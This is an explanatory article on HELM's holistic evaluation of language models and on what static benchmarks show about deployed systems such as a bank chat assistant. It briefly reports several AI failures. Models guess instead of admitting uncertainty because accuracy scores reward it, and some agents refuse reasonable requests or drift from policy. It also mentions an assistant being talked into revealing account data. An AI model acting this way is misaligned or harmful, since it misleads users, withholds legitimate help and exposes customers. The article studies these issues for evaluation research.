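# Holistic multi-metric evaluation of language models, and what static benchmarks can show about deployed systems

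## Benchmarks, language models and deployed systems

A benchmark is a standardized test that gives every program the same tasks and scores the answers by the same rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most benchmarks report one kind of score, usually accuracy (the share of answers that are right). Holistic, or multi-metric, evaluation tests a model on many tasks and scores each task in several ways. It can also measure, for example, how much typos worsen the model's answers or how often its output is toxic. The leading example is the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), which a team at Stanford University published in 2022.

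Companies that build products on these models also read the scores, usually to judge whether the product will work and whether it will help its users. How much they can learn from a score depends on what the test covered and on what comes between the model and the user in the product.

### A model, a test item and a score

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) treats a language model as a black box. The input is a text prompt and a few settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. The output is a text completion, along with the probabilities the model gave to the words. This definition doesn't depend on how the model was built or what data it was trained on, which suits outside researchers, since they often have access to commercial models only through an interface of this kind.

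A benchmark for such a program is a list of instances and a scoring rule. Each instance pairs an input with reference answers, at least one of which is marked as correct. In one HELM instance, the input is a bank customer's message: "Why am I getting declines when trying to make a purchase online?" The model must answer with one of 77 labels, such as "Activate_my_card" or "Refund_not_showing_up", and the label marked as correct is "Declined_transfer".

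The item comes from Banking77, a dataset of 13,083 customer-service queries. Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues released it in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020) to help developers build conversational software. Each label names an intent, meaning what the customer wants. To test a language model on a query, the tester has to put the query in a prompt. A typical prompt, from *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024), has three solved examples, each with a query on one line and its intent on the next, followed by a fourth query whose intent is blank. The model continues the text, and a script compares the continuation with the answer key. After the last query, the script calculates the share of matches.

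The full list of labels in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for BANKING77* includes "declined_card_payment". Most people who buy something online pay by card, so that label seems at least as good as the key's "Declined_transfer", yet a model that chose it would lose the point. The dataset likely has other questionable labels. Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, searched the 10,003 training queries with two automated methods, one for finding labels to which a trained classifier gave a low probability and the other for finding near-identical queries with different labels. Together, the methods flagged over 1,400 queries (14%), including a question about the status of a new card that is labeled "lost_or_stolen_card".

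These errors are suspected, not confirmed. When Ying and Thomas dropped the flagged queries, a simple classifier's accuracy rose from 88.2% to 92.4%, but some of that gain is automatic because they dropped the queries from the test data too. HELM took its items from another collection, RAFT, so the 14% figure does not carry over directly. Still, a model that disagrees with the Banking77 answer key is not always wrong.

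### Why the static design spread

Banking77 is a static single-turn benchmark. Its inputs are fixed, the model answers each one once, and no answer affects the next input.

Much of the design's appeal follows from that last condition, because every model faces identical inputs and a computer can work through thousands of them in parallel. In a conversation, two models that answer the first message differently will get different second messages, so they are no longer taking the same test. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, credits static benchmarks with being standardized, repeatable and easy to compare across models, before turning to what they miss. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) points out an economic advantage, which is that someone writes the test once and anybody can run it again whenever a new model comes out. HELM's first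 round sent 17.4 million queries to 30 models. It required $38,001 in fees for the commercial models and about 19,500 hours of GPU time for the open ones, which is a lot for a university group but very little per answer.

Evaluations must use a sample because nobody can test a model on every possible input under every condition of use. Benchmarks therefore serve as proxies for real-world performance (*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). How good a proxy a benchmark is depends on how it differs from the real world.

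### What a deployed system adds

A deployed system consists of a language model, the instructions and software around it, including the interface, and the people who use it. For example, a bank that puts a language model behind the chat window in its app would get little use from the model alone, so it writes instructions on tone and on what the model must never promise. It connects the model to a search over the bank's help pages and to tools that can look up a payment or freeze a card. It also adds filters that stop certain replies before the customer sees them, and a way to hand the chat to a member of staff. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), modern AI systems rarely consist of a single model working in isolation.

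A customer whose card keeps failing may not write a tidy sentence like those in Banking77. The message might be "it's not working again", and the assistant then has to find out what "it" is, check who the customer is, look up the failed payment and work out the cause. A fraud block, an expired card and a spending limit call for different replies, and some call for an action that the bank would not want the assistant to take by mistake. Picking the right label is at most the first of these steps. Casanueva and colleagues described intent detection as one component of a conversational system and called a wrong intent the first point of failure. The assistant can still fail the customer after choosing the label that the test counts as correct, while a label that the test counts as wrong may do no harm if the assistant asks a follow-up question before it acts.

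"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) states that the object of its evaluation is the language model, "not a scenario-specific system". It uses the same plain style of prompt for all the models so that differences in score reflect the models. It lists financial data and customer service among the genres that HELM does not cover anywhere, although HELM includes Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' messages. This may be an oversight, but the statement is defensible because sorting messages is a small part of customer service.

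A static test can be run on a whole system as well as on a model alone. The bank could run the 77-label quiz through its complete assistant. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* recommends this kind of setup, in which the test stays fixed and the system being tested can be anything from a single model call to a full workflow. This would reveal an instruction or filter in the assistant that makes its answers worse, but it would still test only one message and one reply at a time.

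In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) argue for testing whole systems, because outsiders often cannot separate a model from its built-in tools, and results for the bare model would not represent how the product behaves. They concede that the score then depends on the software around the model, much as if one judged a person more intelligent for holding a calculator. This is a problem for a bank choosing between two models, but it hardly matters to a bank deciding whether to launch, because its customers will get the same software. Burnell and colleagues add that end-to-end tests of the actual workflows are essential before launch, and that their own proposed benchmarks of cognitive ability are no substitute.

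### Four claims that a score may support

Current models do very well on Banking77, at least on its easier parts. In *RuleChef* (2026), the model Kimi-K2-Instruct, working from a prompt alone, labelled over 98% of 200 queries correctly, though these covered only 25 of the 77 intents. Suppose a supplier shows the bank a result like that. The supplier might be making any of four claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

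1. The model did well on these items.
2. The model has the ability that the items stand for.
3. The bank's system will work.
4. The bank's customers will be better off.

An accurate answer key and a correct count are enough to support a claim about performance on the test items themselves. Extending the result to other queries from the same source introduces sampling error. For example, 197 right answers out of 200 are consistent with a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 96% to just over 99%.

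A claim that the model has an ability has to specify which ability. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who showed that the same observations always fit several incompatible generalizations. The bank's 98% is equally consistent with the model understanding what banking customers want, matching short English queries to a given list of labels, or remembering Banking77, which has been public since 2020 and may have been in its training data. More queries of the same sort will not separate these descriptions, but messages from another bank, or messages that contain two problems at once, might. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* gives a more sweeping example of the same overreach, in which someone concludes from an AI system's results on Mathematical Olympiad problems that it reasons about mathematics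 like a human expert.

Even if the ability is real, the claim that the system will work is about the model plus everything the bank has built around it. *Human-on-the-Bridge* lists ways a model with good static scores can fail once it acts as an agent, such as by skipping a tool call, drifting from its policy, or refusing reasonable requests. Reynolds describes a case from law in which vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (made-up content) because of how they had built them. A later preregistered evaluation measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The vendors had argued from the tools' design rather than from a benchmark, but they made the same kind of leap to a claim about the finished product.

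The claim about customers needs evidence from customers and an estimate of what would have happened to them without the assistant. An assistant might resolve 80% of chats and still leave people worse off if the bank closed a telephone line that used to resolve 90% of calls.

Reynolds's main point is that good evidence on one of the four may not support the next, even when every study is sound. A benchmark of the bare model and a trial of the bank's assistant may both be about "customer service" but concern different model versions, customers and outcomes, in which case the first does not support the second. The trial may also make the benchmark unnecessary, since a bank with good evidence that its customers are better off does not need a Banking77 score to confirm it.

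### Validity and reliability

Specialists in educational and psychological testing have dealt with such problems for decades, and AI researchers have adopted their vocabulary. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) defines validity as the extent to which a procedure measures what it purports to measure. Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when irrelevant conditions change, such as the order of the labels in the prompt or the people who wrote the answer key. Because a language model's output can vary by chance, rerunning the same test can also be such a change.

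A test can be reliable without being valid. If the answer key for the online purchase is wrong, a model that answers "declined_card_payment" will lose the point every time. But the score from a single run can't be valid unless it is reliable. If it varies widely with the order of the labels, it is a poor measure of anything else. Liang and colleagues relied on quality checks by the datasets' creators, noted that no common standard of validity existed, and wrote that their evidence for reliability was uneven.

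On one influential account, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out for machine learning, validity belongs to the interpretation or use of a score rather than to the test. In the bank's case, the same 98% can be excellent evidence about the 200 queries and weak evidence about the assistant. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, build their framework for AI evaluation around matching evidence to claims. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) applies the same test to data from systems already in operation, examining which claim a measurement supports, under which conditions and on what assumptions.

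### Benchmarks before HELM

For years, researchers usually tested a model on one dataset and reported one number. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset from 2016, is typical. As models became more general, researchers bundled datasets into collections. GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE reported an accuracy score for each task and a headline average. In 2020 OpenAI tested GPT-3 on 42 datasets, and by 2022 BIG-bench offered a still larger collection. These broader evaluations still mostly measured accuracy.

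Larger collections did not make models easier to compare either, because each developer picked its own tests. Liang and colleagues counted 405 datasets across the major papers on language models. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and Anthropic's Anthropic-LM had no datasets in common. Bommasani, Liang and Lee observe in *Language Models are Changing AI* that some models had essentially no public results. Even a shared dataset did not guarantee a fair comparison. Some developers first trained their models further for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, while others only prompted theirs.

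HELM's designers measured how patchy earlier testing had been. They chose 16 core scenarios, each a use case together with its test items, and searched the literature for earlier results. Developers and other researchers had tested each model on an average of 17.9% of the scenarios, or about three of the sixteen. HELM's first round raised that average to 96.0%, with the same prompts for all 30 models.

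## How the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) is built

Liang and colleagues designed HELM around three principles. A benchmark for general-purpose models should cover many uses and list the ones it leaves out. It should score models on each use in several ways, since accuracy is only one of the things people want from a model. And it should give every model the same tests under the same conditions, so that the results are comparable.

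Liang's team began with a list of the uses and qualities that might matter, called a taxonomy, whereas earlier collections began with existing datasets. The team then picked the part of the list that was feasible to test. The advantage of this order is that everything they listed but didn't pick is a known gap.

### One exam question, from prompt to score

Every evaluation run combines a scenario, a model, an adaptation method and one or more metrics. In the HELM paper's example, the scenario is the set of anatomy questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects. One question is about the term for the body's ability to maintain its normal state, and the options are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis (the correct answer).

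The tester then turns the question into a prompt, a step called adaptation. The prompt opens with a line saying that multiple-choice questions about anatomy follow. Next come solved examples, including one about the pleura (the membrane around the lungs) that ends with "Answer: C". The test question comes last, with its options lettered A to D and nothing after the word "Answer:". The software sets the temperature to 0, which makes the model return its most probable continuation, and limits the output to one token (a word or a piece of one). The model gets the point if that token is "D", the correct answer.

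The software can also attach each of the four options to the question separately, so that the options never appear together in one prompt. The option to which the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer. Liang and colleagues generally prefer the exam format, which shows all the options at once, partly because it takes one query per question instead of four. It also lets the model compare the options, which is necessary if one of them is "none of the above". The choice of format can change a model's score considerably.

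After the last question, the software calculates the metrics. In the paper's illustration, the model answers 57.1% of the questions correctly, which is the only figure a conventional benchmark would report. Accuracy falls to 55.1% when the questions contain typos and similar small changes, and to 52.4% after changes such as switching the dialect. The model's stated probabilities differ from its actual success rate by about 22 percentage points on average.

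### The standard settings

HELM's prompts normally include five solved examples, a number its designers took from OpenAI's work on GPT-3. In a classification task, the examples come from the five most common labels, so for Banking77 at least 72 of the 77 labels have no example in the prompt.

All the questions in a run share the same five solved examples. OpenAI had drawn new examples for each question, which reduces the effect of chance on the score but assumes that the tester has many more than five to draw from. Liang and colleagues thought a fixed set was more realistic. Since the score then depends more on which examples the software happens to pick, they did each run three times with different examples.

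The HELM team capped each scenario at 1,000 test instances. At around 50% accuracy, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a one-point gap between two models may well be due to chance. The team warns that three runs and 1,000 instances may be too few for some of its comparisons to be statistically significant.

HELM uses temperature 0 for tasks with one short correct answer and a higher temperature for longer texts. For summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles, for example, the temperature is 0.3 and the limit is 128 tokens.

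### Sixteen core scenarios and 26 targeted ones

HELM defines a scenario by its task, domain and language. The domain covers what kind of text is used, who wrote it and when. One possible scenario is answering questions about clinical notes that doctors write in English today.

Liang and colleagues looked for tasks among the topics of the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a major conference on language processing. They removed tasks that don't suit a model limited to English text, such as translation and image captioning, and kept those they judged ordinary users would encounter. That left five tasks, and they added a category for miscellaneous classification.

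| Task | Core scenarios | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | NaturalQuestions (with and without a source text), NarrativeQA, QuAC, BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU | Answer questions on web searches, stories, school subjects, common misconceptions and more |
| Information retrieval | MS MARCO (two versions) | Judge whether a web passage answers a search query |
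| Summarization | CNN/DailyMail, XSUM | Summarize a news article |
| Sentiment analysis | IMDB | Label a film review as positive or negative |
| Toxicity detection | CivilComments | Judge whether a reader's comment is toxic |
| Miscellaneous classification | RAFT | Sort texts for 11 practical purposes, including Banking77 |

Nine of the sixteen scenarios test question answering, so this task weighs heavily in any average over all of them. The team picked IMDB because it already came with edited reviews in which a small change reverses the verdict, and CivilComments because its comments were already labeled with the social groups they mention.

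HELM's designers could not test every combination of task, domain and language, so they tried to cover tasks, domains and varieties of English separately. They acknowledge that this can miss interactions among them. For example, a model might detect toxic comments well in general but do badly on comments written by members of a marginalized group.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) calls HELM a landmark but objects that it aggregates existing datasets and doesn't systematically cover the abilities within a domain. This is a fair description of the core scenarios. Banking77, for example, is in HELM because it was already part of RAFT, not because anyone worked out which skills customer service requires and wrote questions for each.

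The objection applies less to the 26 targeted scenarios, some of which Liang's team built from scratch. Each isolates a particular skill or risk, and they fall into seven groups: language, knowledge, reasoning, memorized copyrighted text, disinformation, bias and toxicity. WikiFact, one of the new datasets, tests whether a model can complete factual statements about 86 types of relation, such as that between a country and its capital. In the copyright test, the model receives the beginning of a passage from a book, and the software measures how much of the rest the model reproduces. The team had no automatic measure it trusted for disinformation, so it paid people to judge whether the models' headlines supported a given false claim and looked like real news.

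Of HELM's 42 scenarios, 21 appeared in none of the 33 earlier evaluations that the team examined.

### The matrix of scenarios and metrics

HELM has 16 core scenarios and seven metrics: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Liang and colleagues measured 98 of the 112 possible scenario-metric pairs (87.5%).

Eight of the 14 empty cells are for bias and toxicity on HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA and MMLU. In those scenarios the model only chooses between given answers, so it writes no text that could be biased or toxic. The other six are for calibration, robustness and fairness on the two summarization scenarios, where the team doubted the measurements would be valid. If a tester adds typos to a news article or changes its dialect, it is hard to say how the reference summary should change.

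This approach differs from the more common one of testing accuracy on one dataset and toxicity on another designed to provoke toxic output. The team argues that testers should measure all the qualities in the contexts where people expect to use the model. Doing so makes trade-offs visible, because if a model gains accuracy on a task but loses robustness, both numbers appear in the same row.

However, some pairings of scenario and metric produce uninformative scores. For example, HELM reports a toxicity score for IMDB, where the model should output only the word "Positive" or "Negative". A low score is almost guaranteed there, so it is very little evidence of how the model would write to a customer.

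### Thirty models and the cost of testing them

The 30 models came from 12 organizations. Anyone could download ten of them, 17 were available only through a company's interface, and three were closed models whose owners gave the team access. Testing them took about 12.2 billion tokens over 4,939 runs, each of one model on one scenario. Queries averaged roughly 700 tokens, partly because most prompts repeat the solved examples.

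A few large models accounted for much of the money and computing time spent. J1-Jumbo, from AI21 Labs, cost $10,926 of the $38,001 in commercial fees, and the open model BLOOM used 4,200 of the 19,500 GPU hours. The companies supplied credits to cover the fees, but running every test on all of OpenAI's models was still too expensive. Liang and colleagues therefore gave each part of the benchmark a priority from 1 to 4 and ran every model on the parts with priority 1 or 2.

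The commercial models were live services, so their owners could change them during testing. The team recorded when it sent each query and assumed that the models stayed the same throughout.

### How the team chose the seven metrics

To find out which qualities people want from AI systems, Liang and colleagues read the calls for papers of the main AI conferences and listed every quality that researchers there study, 32 in all. They then sorted thequalities by what a tester would need to measure each one.

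| What the tester needs | Qualities | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's inputs and outputs | Accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity, inference efficiency | 7 |
| Knowledge of how the developer made the model | Privacy, environmental impact, training efficiency, causality and five others | 9 |
| A model with a particular structure | Explainability, provenance | 2 |
| Access to the model's internal workings | Interpretability | 1 |
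| Knowledge of the surrounding system | Reliability, security, maintainability, transparency | 4 |
| Knowledge of the social context | Oversight, user experience, accountability, accessibility, trustworthiness, legality, morality, creativity, emotional intelligence | 9 |

HELM measures the seven qualities in the top row. The team made a few exceptions, such as adding training efficiency and environmental impact where developers had published enough information. It also touched on legality through the copyright test. (Reliability in this table is a property of a system, such as whether it keeps working, and not the consistency of a test.)

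Thirteen of the 25 excluded qualities are in the last two rows. The team left them out because they depend on the system around the model or on the people around that system, both of which change when a company turns a model into a product.

Suppose two banks build assistants on the same model. One lets the assistant freeze cards without confirmation, and nobody on its staff reads the chats. The other requires confirmation and has employees review a sample of chats every day. The second assistant is easier to oversee and probably more secure, but the model's HELM scores are the same for both banks because the calculation includes nothing about either bank. Adding more scenarios under the same rule would not change this. HELM's scores can help a bank choose a model and guess at its weak points, such as trouble with misspelled messages, but they are not evidence that the bank's safeguards will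 catch the model's mistakes.

The same approach shaped the efficiency metric. How long a user waits for an answer depends on the provider's hardware and on how busy the service is. The HELM paper acknowledges that users experience this wait, but rejects it as a basis for comparing models. It uses two estimates instead, one that excludes delays caused by heavy traffic and one that also assumes the same hardware and software for every model. These estimates make sense for ranking models, but a bank could not use them to find out that its customers wait twelve seconds for a reply at busy times.

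I think the rule was still a sensible one for a comparison of this size.

Twenty of the 30 models could not be downloaded, so a metric that required access to a model's internals would have excluded them. Oversight and user experience depend on the product, so a model used in many products has no single score for either.

Black-box access limits what HELM can measure, because the companies decide what their interfaces return. HELM's calibration metric needs the model's probabilities, and the team could not get usable ones from eight of the 30 models, including three from AI21 Labs whose interface returned incorrect values. *HELM Lite* (2023), a smaller successor also from Stanford CRFM, dropped calibration because many newer models did not expose their probabilities.

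### The case for testing the model and not a product

Liang and colleagues regard a language model as an interface and a prompt as something a user types, so they did not search for the wording that suits each model best. Bommasani and colleagues add that prompting strongly affects a model's results, so all models had to be prompted the same way. They also hoped that plain prompts would encourage developers to build models that respond well to ordinary language, without special phrasing for each one.

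Testing every model the same way can still be unfair to some of them. T0++, one of the open models, was designed for prompts without solved examples, but its prompts included five, as they did for the other models. T5 was not designed to follow instructions in a prompt. The HELM paper acknowledges this problem and recommends that developers state how others should test their models.

The distinction between a model and a product is also less clear than the argument implies. Under HELM's definition, anything that takes a prompt and returns text with probabilities can count as a language model, even if it searches the web or a document store before answering. A provider could therefore put part of a product behind the interface, and HELM would test the combination as one model.

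### What the authors list as missing

The HELM paper discusses the benchmark's gaps at length. HELM doesn't cover medicine, finance, education or customer service, all fields where companies increasingly use language technology. It also leaves out languages other than English and newer uses such as writing advertising copy, which startups were already selling in 2022. It has no results by users' age, socioeconomic status, or whether they are native speakers of English. The lack of separate results for non-native speakers would matter to any bank with many immigrant customers.

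"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" lists fraud and spam among the risks it doesn't test. It also omits several prominent models from Google and DeepMind, including PaLM and Chinchilla, because the researchers lacked access to them, and it notes that some products may run on models the public doesn't know exist. Other ways of adapting a model are left out too, such as training it further on a company's own data or having it write out its reasoning before it answers. Either could change which models score best.

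Liang and colleagues intended HELM to be a "living benchmark" that would grow to fill such gaps. But its leaderboards have been closed to new evaluations since June 1, 2026, according to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*.

"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" warns against treating a high or low score as proof that a model is the right or wrong choice in practice. It gives the example of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). GPT-J did not do particularly well on HELM, but it is small and easy to train further, so a company with plenty of its own data might reasonably prefer it. The paper advises practitioners to decide which scenarios and metrics match their own conditions before they look at the results.

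For a chat assistant, the most important gap is interaction. One of the core scenarios, QuAC, consists of questions from conversations, but the model's answer to one question has no effect on the next. The authors deliberately left dialogue to a companion project and put user experience first among the missing metrics they wanted. The companion paper, *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), analyzed 1,015 records of people working with language models. In some cases, the model that did worst on non-interactive tests did as well as the others or better when people used it.

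## How each metric is calculated and what it leaves out

A metric in HELM is a rule that turns a model's outputs on a scenario into a number. Liang and colleagues wanted rules that work on as many scenarios as possible, and accepted that these may be less exact than rules designed for a single use. The bank in the earlier examples has a single use in mind, so it needs to know what each number leaves out.

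### Accuracy

Accuracy in HELM means a scenario's main score, and how it is calculated varies by scenario. For Banking77, the software lowercases the model's answer, removes punctuation and articles, and awards a point if the rest matches the label in the answer key. For one of the two web search scenarios, the score is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage in the model's ranking (1/3 if it comes third), or 0 if there is none in the top ten.

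Short written answers can earn partial credit through the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer) with recall (the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a customer asks how long a transfer takes, and the reference answer is "three working days". The answer "within three days" shares two of its three words with the reference, so precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3. The answer "thirty working days" also gets 2/3, although it is wrong. ROUGE-2, the score for summaries, has a similar problem. It counts the pairs of adjacent words that a summary shares with a reference summary, so a summary can score well and still contain a false statement. HELM therefore adds automatic checks of whether the article supports the summary.

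Whatever the scoring rule, the software averages the results over all test items, which can hide poor performance on one type of item. If a bank's model labels 90% of 900 routine queries correctly but only 60% of 100 fraud reports, its accuracy is 87%. The bank could not tell from that figure that the model misses four in ten fraud reports, or how much each miss would cost.

### Calibration

If a well-calibrated model gives each of 1,000 answers a probability of 0.7, about 700 of them should be correct. A bank could use these probabilities to decide which chats to pass to its staff.

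HELM's main measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The software takes the probability that the model gave to its chosen answer, sorts the predictions by that probability and divides them into ten bins of equal size. In each bin, it compares the average probability with the share of correct answers. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (nᵢ / n) × |pᵢ − aᵢ|

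Here n is the total number of predictions, nᵢ is the number in bin i, pᵢ is their average probability and aᵢ is the share that are correct. The following example has ten predictions and, for simplicity, only two bins.

| Predictions in the bin | Average probability | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and all of it comes from overconfidence in the second bin. The formula uses absolute values so that overconfidence in one bin can't cancel underconfidence in another. (The version for finite samples in the HELM paper's appendix lacks them, apparently by mistake, since the general definition has them.)

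Even a perfectly calibrated model would rarely score exactly zero. With 1,000 test items, each of the ten bins holds 100 predictions, and chance alone can produce an average gap of up to about four percentage points. A model's probabilities can also be useless in practice even when its score is low. A model that is right on 60% of queries and always states a probability of 0.6 has no calibration error, but the bank can't use its probabilities to decide which 40% to pass to staff.

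### Selective accuracy

For this reason, HELM also measures how accurate a model is when it may abstain on the queries it is least sure about. The model in the table (Model A) and a second model (Model B) are each right on six queries out of ten. Model B gives its answers to five queries a probability of 0.99 and gets them all right. It gives its answers to the other five a probability of 0.9 and gets only one right. Model B's ECE is about 0.36, more than twice Model A's. But if each model answers only the five queries it is surest about, Model B is right every time and Model A is still right only 60% of the time.

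HELM reports two figures of this kind. One is accuracy on the 10% of items to which the model gives the highest probabilities. The other is the average accuracy over every cutoff, from answering only the highest-probability item to answering all of them.

Neither measure is quite what a bank needs. An assistant that passed nine chats in ten to staff would save little work, so the 10% figure describes a product few banks would want. A bank would more likely set an accuracy target, such as 98%, and use the same data to calculate what share of chats the model could handle at that level. It would still not know how often a confident label leads to a solved problem, because the model's probability is only that the label is correct.

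### What to do when a service hides the probabilities

Both measures need the model's probabilities, which many services don't provide. Later training can also make these probabilities less reliable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. In these plots, the model was well calibrated after its initial training on text, but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

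A tester without access to probabilities can ask the same question more than once and check whether the answers agree. This takes more queries, and a model that repeats the same mistake will pass. The tester can also tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a given threshold, then check whether it declines the right questions. Kalai and colleagues call the ability to do this behavioral calibration. A tester can audit it by comparing the rates of right and wrong answers at different thresholds, without asking the model to state a probability.

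### Why accuracy rewards guessing

An ordinary accuracy score gives zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting uncertainty scores none. Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps explain why models still hallucinate, because developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores.

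A review of ten widely used benchmarks found that nine, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up content.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the prompt and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

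p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. For a target of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives it as 2.) A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer, while one that is 60% sure has an expected score of −0.6 points and should abstain.

The paper also explains mathematically why models have so much to be unsure about. It starts from the idea that producing a true statement is at least as hard as recognizing one. It considers a test that uses the model's own probabilities to sort statements, half of them valid and half random errors. It proves that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate on this test, provided that the model is well calibrated and errors far outnumber valid answers. Birthdays are a good example because each person has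 364 wrong ones and no pattern links names to dates. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but the paper argues that the usual scores discourage this.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested the argument on four leading models of late 2025, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, then checked whether its two answers were consistent. The first answer counted if they were, and otherwise the model abstained. The table compares results with this check and without it. The shares of wrong answers are approximate and derived from the published scores.

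| Model | Correct, without → with the check | Wrong, without → with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers by about 30 points and its correct answers by seven. Most banks would accept that, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the prompt, a version of the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher.

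The experiment shows that accuracy can make a useful safeguard look bad, but not how much of current models' guessing comes from benchmarks. Measuring that would require training similar models under different scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that does well with one in the prompt may still guess without it.

HELM's accuracy scores have the same flaw. On the anatomy question about homeostasis, for example, only the right letter earns a point. Selective accuracy partly makes up for this, but the tester discards the doubtful answers afterwards, which doesn't reveal whether the model would have declined to answer. A bank would also have to choose the penalty for wrong answers itself, because no benchmark can supply the cost of each error. A wrong answer about branch opening hours costs the bank much less than one about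 whether a customer is liable for a fraudulent payment.

### Robustness

To measure robustness, the software makes small changes to each test item and records the model's worst result on any version:

Robustness = (1/n) × Σ (lowest score on any version of item i)

The original query counts as one of the versions, so robustness can never be higher than accuracy. Suppose a model gets eight of ten queries right as written and eight right with typos, but only seven right in both versions. Its robustness is 70%, although it scored 80% on each version.

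For its main results, HELM changes the text in several ways at once. It puts the text in lower case and contracts phrases such as "it is" to "it's". Each word with an entry in Wikipedia's list of common misspellings has a 10% chance of being misspelled. HELM also replaces each space with one to three spaces. "I am still waiting for the card" might become "i'm still  waiting for teh   card". Making all the changes together takes fewer queries than testing each one separately, but readers then can't tell from the score whether the spelling or the spacing caused a failure.

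None of these changes should affect the right answer, so a model could pass by reacting to a single keyword that survives them. Contrast sets test for this with small edits that do change the answer. For instance, if "my new card hasn't arrived" becomes "my new card has arrived but doesn't work", a model that only notices "new card" will get one of them wrong. People have to write such edits by hand because no general program can make them and work out the new answer. HELM uses existing contrast sets for two of its scenarios, the film reviews in IMDB and the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ.

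"Worst case" here means the model's worst result on a few mildly altered versions of an input. An adversarial attack searches for the most damaging input, usually through many queries, each based on the model's earlier answers. Liang and colleagues did not run such attacks because testing 30 models this way would have taken too many queries. They also left out tests in which people try to make a model misbehave, because these are hard to run at scale.

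"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" did not test robustness to broader shifts in the data, such as a move from one kind of customer to another. That would require test items labeled by source or group, and information about each model's training data, which companies often keep secret. A good robustness score would suggest that a bank's assistant can cope with a customer's typos. The bank could not learn from it whether a fraudster could talk the assistant into revealing an account balance, or what will happen when the bank launches a product that no training data mentions.

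### Fairness

HELM measures fairness in two ways. The first is to change the social group that a test item suggests and see whether accuracy falls. The software can replace Standard American English words with African American English equivalents, swap pronouns, turn "grandfather" into "grandmother", or replace first names and surnames with ones more common in another group. It makes matching changes to the reference answer, then uses the same worst-case formula as for robustness.

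This approach works on almost any scenario with short answers because it doesn't require knowing who wrote the text. Also, if only a name has changed and the model now gets the question wrong, the name is the likely cause.

The substitutions leave most of the original author's text unchanged. Replacing words from a list doesn't reproduce the grammar of African American English, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their version is not a strong simulation. They make replacements wherever they can and expect this to overstate the gaps between groups, which they prefer to understating them. The names also depend on American statistics that change over time, and the surname lists handle people who change their names on marriage poorly.

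The second method compares accuracy on actual texts that come from, or mention, different groups. It can pick up differences in grammar and subject matter that no word list contains, so it is closer to the disparities people would experience. But it needs test items with group labels, which most datasets lack. HELM has these labels for CivilComments and for some collections of English from different countries and communities.

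However, a measured gap between groups is harder to explain than the effect of swapping a name. If a model does worse on one group's messages, the cause may be their dialect, or the messages may be harder. The group labels in TwitterAAE, a collection of tweets, are also estimates from a statistical model that uses each tweet's text and the census area where it was posted.

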